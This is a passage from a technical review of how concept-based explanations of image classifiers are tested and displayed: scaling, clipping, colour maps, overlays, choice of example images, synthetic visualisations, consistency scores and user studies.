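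Using the same weights at every position raised the accuracy and made the classifiers much less likely to rely on the corners. None of the directions fully matched its label. A TCAV score or contribution for a direction like the standard one for "car" partly describes the road, so if a figure uses such a direction, its caption should mention the road or the authors should learn a better direction.

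### Which test fits which claim

People can also manipulate concept explanations, for example by adding invisible noise to a photograph, so a concept map that passes tests on ordinary photographs may still fail on altered ones.

| Claim in the figure | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The concept map depends on what the network learned | Scramble the layers between the pixels and the concept | The signed ranking of the patches hardly changes |
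| The map shows a contribution to the class | Scramble the layers above the concept | The map stays identical |
| The concept is more than an arbitrary pattern | Repeat the procedure, including the selection of examples, with random directions, a shuffled SAE or an untrained network | The control pictures are equally convincing |
| The marked pixels are enough to activate the concept | Insert pixels and record the activation | The activation recovers no faster than with a random order |
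| The concept needs the marked pixels | Delete pixels with at least two kinds of replacement and record the activation | The activation survives |
| The marked pixels affected the class through this concept | Delete pixels and record the concept's contribution | The contribution hardly changes |
| The method finds true causes | Use controlled pictures and confirm what the network relies on | The map marks something that has no effect |
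| The concept deserves its name | Change the backgrounds and compare the map with object masks | Accuracy falls towards chance, or the map marks other things |
| The map agrees with where people see the object | Measure overlap with human masks | The overlap is no better than for a uniform map |
| Readers can add up the printed contributions to get the output | Use SURF, within its limits | The sum is far from the network's output |

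## Turning attribution numbers into colours

The tests above use a map's numbers, but readers see only the colours that plotting code makes from them. The code has to combine colour channels, set a scale and overlay the result on a photograph, and each step can turn correct numbers into a misleading picture.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, judge a display by four principles. The colours should match the proportions of the numbers (graphical integrity), and a large fraction of the important evidence should be visible (coverage). The marked regions should have a clear form (morphological clarity), and the reader should still be able to see the photograph (layer separation). These principles often conflict, so authors have to decide which matters most for their claim.

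### Colour channels and signs

Pixel attribution methods usually return three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, but a heatmap can show only one. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared four ways of combining them on networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains. The table adds two other common rules, the plain sum and the sum of absolute values, and applies all six to two pixels with opposite effects:

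| Rule | Pixel with 3, −2, 1 | Pixel with −3, 2, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | −2 |
| Mean | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Largest value | 3 | 2 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 3 |
| Root mean square | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 6 |

Only the sum and the mean show that the pixels have opposite effects. Only the sum preserves completeness without a correction, because the mean is a third of the sum. Taking the largest value gives the second pixel a positive score even though that pixel lowers the output overall. The last three rules keep the size of the effect but not its direction.

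Software often discards the sign of an attribution without the author asking for it. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, an introduction to integrated gradients by its inventors, adds the absolute values of the colour channels' attributions. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, correctly adds the signed values, but then takes the absolute value of the sum by default.

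In Tětková and colleagues' tests, no rule was best for every attribution method. The root mean square, which discards the sign, generally agreed best with human annotations on one of their two measures. That agreement is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it is a poor reason to discard the sign. They advise first choosing a rule based on what the map should mean, then looking for an attribution method that works well with it.

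Some authors keep the sign of each attribution until the last step and then show only the positive values. In an earlier example, three patches contributed 1, 3 and −2 to a concept's activation of 2. Without the negative patch, the visible values add up to 4, twice the real activation.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that negative values often lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. These negative values clutter the picture and add little information. Occasionally a whole object is negative, which means that it counted against the class. The researchers recommend looking at both signs first and hiding the negative values only if most of them are redundant.

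### Separate and shared scales

Plotting code has to fit the numbers into a fixed range of colours, often 256 levels from 0 to 255. Dividing all the values by the same constant keeps them in proportion. The constant determines which maps a reader can compare.

Suppose the attribution map for "wheel" peaks at 0.80 in a picture of a bus and at 0.02 in a picture of a beach. If the code divides each map by its own maximum, both peaks become 1 and get the strongest colour. A reader will think the network found a wheel on the beach as clearly as on the bus. If it divides both maps by 0.80, the beach peak falls to 2.5% of the range, or about level 6 of 255.

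Scaling each image separately is a common default. Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library, maps the lowest and highest values in each single-channel image to the two ends of the colour scale unless the author sets limits. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, likewise scale each activation map to run from 0 to 1.

The effect also appears in an introduction to integrated gradients on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog. To show why plain gradients fail, the post displays the gradients for a photograph of a fireboat at increasing levels of brightness. At full brightness, gradient times input accounts for only 0.000046 of a score of 0.99996, yet the gradient picture is as vivid as the others. According to the post, the brightness of each gradient picture was adjusted separately, and the last few would otherwise look nearly black.

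Tětková and colleagues therefore use one constant for a whole set of explanations from the same method. But level 6 of 255 is practically black, so readers can't see where the weak activation on the beach is. If its location matters, the author can add a second panel on its own scale and print the peak value beside each panel.

Methods that work with named concepts can take the constant from example pictures. Elisha and colleagues average the activations of a concept's examples, compute the concept's map for that average and use the map's largest value as the concept's fixed reference. Values above the reference get the strongest colour. Since each concept has its own reference, equally bright maps of two concepts mean only that both are about as strong as in their typical examples.

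De Santis and colleagues also set a lower limit, which they take from pictures without the concept. Their code subtracts this limit before scaling, which removes the faint response that even unrelated pictures produce but changes the ratios between values. With limits of 0.2 and 1.0, for example, values of 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.25 and 0.75, so the second value looks three times as large as the first instead of twice as large.

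Stretching a map from its lowest value to its highest also subtracts, and it is riskier because the lowest value comes from the map itself. A nearly uniform map with values from 0.50 to 0.52 will fill the whole colour range and appear to have a sharp focus. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) scales activations more safely, dividing each unit's values by their largest absolute value over the whole data set. This keeps zero at zero, which is necessary because a zero means that the pattern is absent.

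### Outliers and clipping

One extreme pixel can make the rest of a map invisible. Suppose "wheel" covers 2,000 pixels in each picture, with a value of 0.80 on the bus and 0.02 on the beach, and everything else is zero. Each picture has 224 by 224 pixels. Now add a single pixel of 8.0 to the bus picture. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways to choose the top of the scale, which here give these positions on the colour range:

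| Top of the scale | Outlying pixel (8.0) | Bus wheel (0.80) | Beach (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each map's maximum | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Maximum of the set | 100% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Each map's 99th percentile | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99th percentile of the set | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |

The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of pixels don't exceed, and clipping gives everything above it the strongest colour. This lets readers compare the wheel with the beach again, but the outlying pixel looks the same as the rest of the wheel although its value is ten times as large. Tětková and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of the whole set of images, because it is comparable between images and one pixel barely affects it.

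A percentile taken over the whole set can fail when a concept is rare. If only one picture in a hundred contained the wheel, its 2,000 pixels would make up 0.04% of the set. The 99th percentile would then be a background value, and clipping there would erase the differences within the wheel. By default, Captum instead sets the cap so that the pixels above it hold about 2% of a map's total attribution.

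Attribution maps are often uneven enough to need clipping. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain the prediction "fireboat" and displayed the positive values in proportion to their size. The picture showed some water jets on the left but not the boat or the jets on the right. It looked almost the same as a picture of only the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution (ignoring signs). Across 63 images and three attribution methods, showing 80% of the total took about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels.

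In the fireboat map, the highest value was about 25 times the value of the faintest pixel needed to show 75% of the attribution. If the highest value is given brightness level 255, that pixel gets about level 10 and looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile cut the ratio to 5, which raised the pixel to about level 50 and made it visible, but also made the top 1% of pixels all look alike.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) clip much more in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, where they also set everything below the 80th percentile to the lowest colour. This would leave a fifth of the picture coloured even if the map were pure noise, so the presence of a coloured area isn't evidence that the network found anything.

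Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare clipped and unclipped maps for a network that grades an eye disease. For this comparison, they clipped values above the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. Across 87 retinal photographs, the doctors preferred the unclipped maps by about two to one. They said the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant features, while the unclipped maps more often missed important ones. The researchers concluded that they had clipped too much.

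These preferences measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In one retinal photograph, the clipped map highlighted a notch that has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the network used the notch to infer the make of camera, which would help it predict the grade of the disease if some cameras had photographed more patients with certain grades. Someone checking the network for faults would want the map to show the notch.

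### Smoothing, thresholds and outlines

When a picture 224 pixels wide is printed 3 centimetres wide, each pixel is about 0.13 millimetres across. Scattered pixels of that size are hard to see on paper, so authors often smooth the map or mark a region. This is reasonable if the figure's claim is about a region, such as "the evidence is on the front wheel".

Smoothing replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood. Averaged over three-by-three blocks, a single pixel of 9 surrounded by zeros becomes nine pixels of 1. The total stays the same (apart from losses at the picture's border), but the peak falls to a ninth. Neighbouring values of 5 and −5 can cancel out, which removes the clutter around edges but may also hide that the network depended on the edge. If the aim is to show a region's net effect, smoothing should therefore come before taking absolute values or dropping negatives.

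Sundararajan and colleagues clean up the map with two standard image operations. Closing fills small holes in the marked area, and opening removes small isolated specks. They warn that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case the cleaned map misrepresents the network. They therefore suggest treating the clean-up as a separate setting.

They also draw outlines, which leave the photograph visible. Their code marks every pixel that still has a non-zero value and groups touching pixels into regions. It then ranks the regions by the attribution inside them, keeps the top few and draws only their borders. In a second comparison with 51 retinal photographs, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped maps by about two to one, although the outlines missed important features more often. An outline shows where a region is, but not how strong the attribution is or how it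 varies inside the region.

A threshold can also change whether a map seems to match an object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks (areas cut out at a threshold). For each picture, participants saw nine versions of one map with different thresholds and selected those that captured the object. As the actual overlap between map and object increased, people accepted more of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks, probably because they could ignore faint areas in a heatmap but not in a mask.

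For heatmaps, the lower cut-off affected people's judgements most. Out of nine versions, people accepted an average of 3.59 for maps that covered too much and 2.41 for maps that covered too little. An author who adjusts the cut-off until the map looks right can therefore make it fit the object without changing any attribution values. It is safer to choose a rule before looking at the pictures, such as outlining the smallest set of pixels that holds 80% of the positive attribution.

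### Colour maps

A colour map assigns a colour to each number. "Jet", a popular rainbow map, runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. The standard formula for perceived lightness, where 0 is black and 100 is white, gives these values:

| Position on the scale | Colour | Lightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Dark blue | 13 |
| 12.5% | Blue | 32 |
| 37.5% | Cyan | 91 |
| 62.5% | Yellow | 97 |
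| 87.5% | Red | 53 |
| 100% | Dark red | 25 |

From blue to cyan, the value rises by a quarter of the scale and the lightness rises by 59. From cyan to yellow, the value rises by another quarter, but the lightness rises by only 6. A concept map that fades evenly from a wheel into the road will therefore seem to have a sharp border where the lightness changes quickly, and a reader may mistake it for the wheel's rim. The colour for the strongest value is also darker than those in the middle of the scale, and in a black-and-white print it looks about the same as the colour for a value at 8% of the scale.

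A colour map whose lightness rises steadily avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues used one that runs from dark red to bright yellow, and Matplotlib's current default, viridis, runs from dark purple to yellow. Cividis, which Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow published in 2018, runs from dark blue to yellow and is designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

Signed maps need a neutral colour at zero and equal limits on both sides. For patches with values of 1, 3 and −2, the scale should run from −3 to 3. If the software stretches it from −2 to 3 instead, zero falls 40% of the way along the scale. On a blue-white-red map, a patch that contributes nothing then looks pale blue, as if it were evidence against the concept, and a patch with a value of 0.5 looks white.

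Tětková and colleagues use white for zero, red for negative values and green for positive ones. Many colour-blind readers confuse red with green, so blue and red are a better pair.

There is less evidence that better colours help people understand a model. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang et al., 2025) asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether a network's predictions were correct. It compared Cividis with two blue-to-red maps (blue-white-red and Coolwarm). Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, and didn't differ significantly between colour maps. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, felt less confident than the others and found the task harder. The gap in confidence was larger with Cividis than with blue-white-red, even though Cividis was designed for people with colour blindness.

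The study didn't include the rainbow colour map, so these results don't count for or against it. Participants were also nearly guessing, which left little room for a colour map to improve their accuracy. Part of the problem with Cividis may be that it has no neutral colour for zero, while some of the heatmaps had both positive and negative values. The study is a good reason to test a figure on readers even when its colour map is described as accessible.

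### Overlays

An overlay helps readers match the map to the photograph, but it mixes the map's brightness with the photograph's. If the code averages a greyscale map with the photograph, a patch of snow with a brightness of 0.9 and an attribution of 0.1 gets $(0.9+0.1)/2=0.50$, and a black tyre with a brightness of 0.1 and an attribution of 0.8 gets $(0.1+0.8)/2=0.45$. The snow looks brighter although its attribution is an eighth of the tyre's.

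Multiplying has a similar effect. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog multiplies the photograph by the map so that unimportant pixels go dark. After multiplication, the snow has a value of 0.09 and the tyre 0.08. A completely black object stays black, however important it is.

A coloured map is easier to tell apart from the photograph under it, unless the photograph contains the same colours. Singla and Feizi add a jet map to the colour photograph and divide the result by its largest value. Jet shows zero as dark blue, so areas with no activation get a blue tint. The largest value also varies between pictures, so the same activation on the same grey road can look different in two figures.

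Sundararajan and colleagues place the colours over a grey version of the photograph. The photograph's colours then no longer clash with the map's, but the brightness of the two still mixes. Readers can switch between the map and the original on a screen, while a printed paper can show the untouched photograph, the map alone with a colour bar, and an outline on the photograph to connect them.

### How much of the total the figure shows

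Many of these steps break completeness. The patches with values of 1, 3 and −2 make this easy to check:

| Step | Values afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, −2 | 2 |
| Divide by 3 | 0.33, 1, −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average all three | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2 |
| Drop negative values | 1, 3, 0 | 4 |
| Take absolute values | 1, 3, 2 | 6 |
| Stretch from lowest to highest | 0.6, 1, 0 | 1.6 |
| Clip values above 2 | 1, 2, −2 | 1 |
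| Keep only values above 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 |

A reader who knows the constant can undo the division. Averaging keeps the total but loses the differences between patches. After the other steps, the displayed values no longer add up to the activation, even if the underlying attribution is complete. The author can still print the correct total if the code computes it before any of these steps.

A caption can also report the share of the attribution that the figure displays. If $R_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ and $V$ is the set of visible pixels, the share is

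$$\frac{\sum_{p\in V}|R_p|}{\sum_p |R_p|}.$$

The absolute values prevent positive and negative pixels from cancelling out. If the figure keeps only the patch with a value of 3, the share is 3/6, or 50%. Reporting the share for the fireboat picture, about 8%, would have warned readers that the missing boat might be an effect of the display.

Clipping needs a separate number because clipped pixels stay visible. In the bus picture, the attributions total 1,608, and clipping the outlying pixel from 8.0 to 0.80 removes 7.2 (0.4%). The caption could read, "Colour shows all of the attribution. Values above 0.80 share the strongest colour, which hides 0.4% of the total."

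## Choosing example images, and what readers learn from them

A map on one photograph shows where a concept is, but readers can rarely tell from it what the concept means. A patch over the front wheel of a bus could stand for wheels, tyres, circles or black rubber. Most figures therefore add a row of other photographs that activate the same concept, and readers work out its meaning from what the photographs have in common.

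To make the row, an author runs a collection of images through the network, scores each image for the concept and keeps the highest-scoring few. The score is usually the sum, mean or maximum of the concept's activation map, and this choice alone can change the row. Achtibat and colleagues compared the sum and the maximum for filters in VGG-16. For one filter, the images with the largest sums had a maritime theme, but those with the largest maximums mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs. For another, the maximum produced bow ties and neckties, while the sum produced round shapes and the colour orange. A sum favours patterns that fill the picture, such as water, while a maximum favours compact ones, such as a bow tie. Since nobody knows a concept's size in advance, both rows are worth looking at.

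### What the strongest images leave out

A concept can mean one thing where it is strongest and another where it is weaker. Suppose a concept is active in 1,000 of 50,000 photographs. It responds to roulette wheels in 50 of them, with values between 6 and 9, to bus wheels in 250, with values between 3 and 6, and to clock faces in the other 700, with values below 3. The network uses the concept only to recognise school buses. Here is what a row of nine images would contain under four selection rules:

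| Rule | Roulette wheels | Bus wheels | Clock faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Three from each third of the activation range | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random choice among active images (average) | 0.45 | 2.25 | 6.3 |
| Highest contribution to "school bus" | 0 | 9 | 0 |

If the three groups average 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5, roulette wheels account for only 15% of the concept's total activation, but a reader of the first row would call the concept "roulette wheel".

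Sampling across the range of activations is the best way to find out whether the concept's meaning changes, but it gives rare and common groups the same space. A random sample shows how common each group is, although most of its images may have activations too weak to matter for any prediction. The sample has to come from the active images, because nine photographs drawn from the whole collection would include at least one active image less than a fifth of the time. Choosing images by contribution shows what the network uses the concept for, but leaves out everything else that activates it.

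Top images are still useful because the pattern is usually easiest to see in them, but they are a problem when they are the only evidence for a general claim. If a figure has room for two rows, it could show a random sample in a row under the top images, with the activation printed under each picture. Readers could then check whether the name still fits at ordinary activation strengths.

### The image collection

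A row of example images can only show what is in the collection it is drawn from. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a "Brazil" concept in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or text. They found one that activated on their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were lamps. They concluded that the concept doesn't reliably detect Brazil. Someone with only the Brazil pictures could easily have published a convincing row with the wrong label.

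In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset, the labelled image collection used to interpret a network. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

NetDissect names a neuron after the labelled concept whose regions best match the neuron's strong activations. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names when used with the two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For example, it named neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A second method identifies labelled concepts that predict the network's answer. For an ice hockey arena, the leading concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

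The directions that TCAV uses also changed. For 32 concepts common enough in both collections, the two versions of a direction were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1. Each version still detected its concept fairly well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' different contents explain much of this. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was among the leading concepts for a cornfield only with Pascal.

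These methods rely on labels, so the experiments don't show how much a row of top images would change. But the row has the same weakness, because another collection may contain stronger or different examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the network's training data, which suits a claim about what the network learned. If the claim is about how the network behaves in a hospital or on a road, the row should also include images from there.

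In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had a language model name each SAE concept from its top five images. Choosing those five from a larger collection improved the names, but the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images.

### The concepts that nobody sees

Authors choose which concepts to show as well as which images. The larger SAEs of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues have 16,384 concepts, so a figure with five of them shows 0.03% of the total. If the authors picked the five clearest, readers learn that clear concepts exist but not how common they are.

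Automatic filters have a similar effect. Before drawing an overview of their concepts, Ferrando and colleagues removed those whose best available name scored poorly on two tests, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 active concepts. The filtered overview is easier to read, but it can't show how interpretable the full set is.

Random selection fixes this with little extra work. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew concepts at random from several ranges of their consistency score, described below, so that their figure includes poor examples as well as good ones.

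### Choosing images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues' alternative to top images is relevance maximisation, or RelMax. It replaces the activation in the image's score with the relevance that Concept Relevance Propagation assigns to the concept for a class $k$:

$$T_{\text{act}}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x),\qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x)=\sum_i R_i(x\mid k).$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the concept's activation at position $i$ in image $x$, and $R_i(x\mid k)$ is its relevance there. The maximum can replace the sum, as with activation.

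The two scores can choose different images because later layers may cancel an activation. Suppose the next unit subtracts concept 2 from concept 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If a photograph activates the concepts at 9 and 10, the unit outputs 0 and passes no relevance back to either concept. If a second photograph activates them at 4 and 1, the unit outputs 3. If the unit's relevance is also 3, concept 1 receives 4 and concept 2 receives −1. Ranking by activation puts the first photograph at the top of concept 1's row, although the network didn't use the concept there.

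This happened with a VGG-16 filter that responds to both cars and coarse patterns. The images that activated it most strongly showed brightly coloured cars and vegetables. The classes ranked highest by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", which suggests that the network mainly used the pattern to recognise reptile scales. For the most relevant image, an alligator, the filter ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the relevance (ignoring signs). For the most activating image, an ambulance, it ranked 27th with 0.8%.

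In a simpler example, a filter in the first layer of a bird classifier had green top images, but its most relevant images were yellow. The filter's weights favour green and suppress blue, so it responds to yellow too. Another filter in the same layer also had green top images, but it suppresses red and responds much less to yellow. The top images made the two filters look alike even though the network used them for different colours.

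Choosing images by relevance can also reveal a fault that the top-activating images don't show. Filter 361, which helped to expose the watermarks described earlier, activated most strongly on spider's webs and whiskers, but its most relevant images mostly showed written characters.

RelMax rows were also more stable. Achtibat and colleagues selected rows with the sum and again with the maximum, and the two sets of relevance rows overlapped more than the two sets of activation rows. Stability doesn't prove that a row is right, and they acknowledge it is hard to measure which row explains a concept better. They suggest using both relevance and activation rows, since each gives a different view.

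The caption of a relevance row needs to name the class, because the same concept can have different rows for "laptop" and "remote control". The row also has the same weaknesses as the attribution rule used to compute relevance. It favours positive relevance, so it leaves out images in which the concept counted against the class, and showing those takes another row. Choosing images by relevance rather than activation makes less difference in the penultimate layer, where the weights are fixed. If a concept's weight for a class is positive, activation and contribution rank the images in the same order. The rows can still differ if the images are ranked by the concept's contribution to each image's own class.

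Even well-chosen images can mislead readers who see them whole. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' rows, the filter was responding to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner of a photograph, although the photograph seemed to fit the concept because of its field of flowers. They admit that a red spot on a bird's head also distracted them from the stripes on its breast, which the filter was responding to. They therefore crop each image to the receptive field of the strongest position, trace the activation to the pixels, and black out everything below 40% of the resulting map's maximum. This helps readers see the common pattern but removes the surroundings they need to judge whether the tracing is right.

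### Synthetic images

Feature visualisation avoids the image collection altogether. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's activation, in search of

$$x^*=\arg\max_x a(x).$$

Without constraints, the result often looks like meaningless noise, so researchers add terms that favour natural-looking pictures. These terms make the picture more plausible but not more faithful. According to Achtibat and colleagues, user studies found that people find synthetic images harder to interpret than real ones.

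Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations depict almost anything. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy on new images. A few extra units then made a feather unit work as before on photographs but behave like a doughnut unit on synthetic pictures, so visualising it produced a doughnut. They also made visualisations of units show the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

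Few authors have a reason to sabotage their own figures, so the test on an ordinary network matters more here. Geirhos and colleagues took an unmodified Inception-V1, an older convolutional network, and generated a synthetic picture to visualise the unit for each class. They then compared the activations that this picture and real photographs of the class produced in each layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only after that. This means a synthetic picture of a cat activates the "cat" unit mostly through different intermediate patterns than a photograph of a cat does.

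The test covered one network and one visualisation method. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing can lack photographic texture and still show a cat. But the mismatch extended into layers that researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should share those parts with a photograph of one.

They also prove a limit that better pictures can't remove. Suppose a reader knows which images give the lowest and highest possible activations, and what those activations are. For example, if the input is a single number between 0 and 1, with an activation of 0 at one end and 1 at the other, the activation might stay near 0 until just before the end, or jump to almost 1 right after the start. Both functions have the same extremes, so the reader can do no better than guess 0.5 in between, which can be wrong by almost 0.5. The theorem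 extends this to neural networks in general. For any method of predicting activations from the extremes, there is a network with those extremes on which the method does no better than guessing the midpoint.

This is a worst case, and trained networks may not be as extreme. But the same reasoning applies to a row of top photographs, which also shows only the function's highest values. Images from the middle and lower end of the range supply some of the missing information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and combining them with real images and other methods.

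### Measuring whether the regions share a meaning

Judging a row by eye takes time and varies between people. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues proposed the C²-score to measure automatically whether the highlighted regions show similar things. It uses DINOv2 as an outside judge. For each image $I$, DINOv2 and a second network that enlarges its output provide a vector $H(I)_p$ at every pixel $p$. The method averages these vectors, weighted by the concept's map $M^k_p(I)$, which it scales to have no negative values and add up to 1:

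$$E^k(I)=\sum_p M^k_p(I)\,H(I)_p .$$

If the map covers a helmet, $E^k(I)$ is roughly DINOv2's description of the helmet. The method then compares the descriptions from all pairs of images:

$$\text{Consistency}^k=\sum_{I\ne J}S^k_I\,S^k_J\,\cos\!\big(E^k(I),E^k(J)\big).$$

The weight $S^k_I$ is image $I$'s share of the concept's activation, so the strongest images count most. Suppose three images have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two show helmets and have a cosine of 0.9, and the third shows something else and has a cosine of 0.1 with both, the consistency is $2(0.135+0.010+0.006)=0.302$. If all three matched perfectly, the consistency would be 0.62, not 1, because the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself. A concept that is active in only a few images therefore can't have a consistency near 1.

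A concept that occurs only in photographs of terriers would get an inflated consistency score, because any two regions from terrier photographs are somewhat alike. The C²-score therefore subtracts the consistency of random maps on the same images and averages the result over all concepts. Random maps scored 0.0005 on the full ImageNet test set but averaged 0.40 within a single class. A terrier concept's score would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, while the score of a concept shared by many classes would barely change.

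In a late layer of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the plain channels of the same kind of network. This is good evidence that the SAE's concepts are more uniform than single channels, at least as measured by DINOv2 on the images that activate them most strongly. The evaluation used only the top 5% of the images that activate each concept (or at least ten) and dropped concepts active in fewer than five. In the roulette-wheel example, the top 5% would be the 50 roulette wheels, so the concept would look perfectly consistent.

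The score also depends on which things DINOv2 represents as similar. A concept for gentle curves might highlight a banana, a bridge and a coat hanger. If DINOv2 represents them mainly as different objects, the concept will score poorly even though it responds to only one property. A concept that responds to two different things would score too well if DINOv2 represented them as nearly the same. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that DINOv2's limits for this purpose are an open question.

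They compared the C²-score with people's ratings of late-layer concepts. The two rankings were positively correlated for all 38 participants, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. So the score is a reasonable measure of whether a concept looks coherent, but not of whether it is faithful, because image regions can share a meaning without having caused the activation.

### Do maps help people understand the images?

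The 38 ratings came from a study of whether people find the concepts interpretable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts at random from a FaCT version of DenseNet-121, along with 60 plain channels. Participants saw the ten strongest images for a concept and rated how interpretable and consistent it was, from 1 to 5. Each FaCT concept had one version with maps of the contributing pixels and one without, and no participant saw both. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels.

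The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average and helped less in late layers. This makes sense because an early concept such as "upward curve" may occupy a small part of each of ten otherwise unrelated photographs. Ratings rose most for a background concept, by 3 points, and for a curve concept, by 2.5.

But the plot of this comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or lower without maps, which makes regression to the mean likely. With 38 people in ten groups, about four people rated each version. Some concepts got a low average because they were hard to interpret, and others because they happened to get strict raters. When another four people rate the same concepts, those that had strict raters will tend to score higher even if the maps do nothing.

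A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the concepts' true scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the average of four ratings has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The concepts that score 2.5 or lower the first time would then average about 1.97 in that round and 2.32 in the second. This rise of 0.35, most of the reported gain, would occur even if the maps had no effect.

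The smaller gain in late layers is some evidence that the maps had a real effect, since the same cut-off applied there, but noisier ratings for early concepts could also produce that difference. Comparing all 200 concepts would remove the problem. Another option is to select the low-scoring concepts using half the ratings and measure the gain against the other half. The two largest gains are the least reliable, because picking the extremes after the fact favours lucky results.

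### Can people use what they have learned?

Ratings measure whether people feel they understand a concept. In a stricter test, people try to work out something about the network, and researchers check their answers.

Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations and decided whether the border had influenced the prediction. Each method had its own group of 25 people, recruited online without regard to technical knowledge:

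| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The group with integrated gradients did hardly better than guessing, but reported the highest confidence and gave its maps one of the best ratings for clarity. The group with concept maps and examples gave the lowest clarity rating but was right most often. Researchers who had only asked people how clear the explanations were would have picked the wrong method.

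The task suited the concept method because participants knew which fault to look for and the border was easy to recognise in a row of examples. Finding an unknown fault would be harder. Participants also saw maps and examples together, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of images contributed.

Concepts gave a much smaller advantage in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of 125 people. Participants who saw explanations with eight named concepts predicted the network's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images. The results varied so much between people that this difference is weak evidence that either format is better. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the list had eight, but only 56.8% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32.

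Other studies also give little reason to assume that explanations help. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people which attributes of computer-generated pictures a network relied on. Those who only compared pictures with the network's predictions did better than those given concept explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps on 1,150 people and found that the heatmaps' usefulness varied widely between three tasks. In *HIVE* (2022), a study with nearly 1,000 participants, explanations made people trust even wrong predictions and didn't let them tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the more recent study of heatmap colours by Labarta and colleagues, accuracy was close to guessing.

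The border experiment shows that concept pictures can help a great deal when the question suits them, but in the other studies the benefit didn't automatically carry over. An author who claims that a figure helps people find shortcuts should test whether it does, and include a comparison group that sees only images and predictions.

### A name is another claim

Readers can form their own idea of a concept from a row of images, but naming the concept "wheel" implies that wheels activate it and other things mostly don't, even in images the figure doesn't show. If the figure also gives the concept's contribution, the name implies that the network used wheels to reach its answer.

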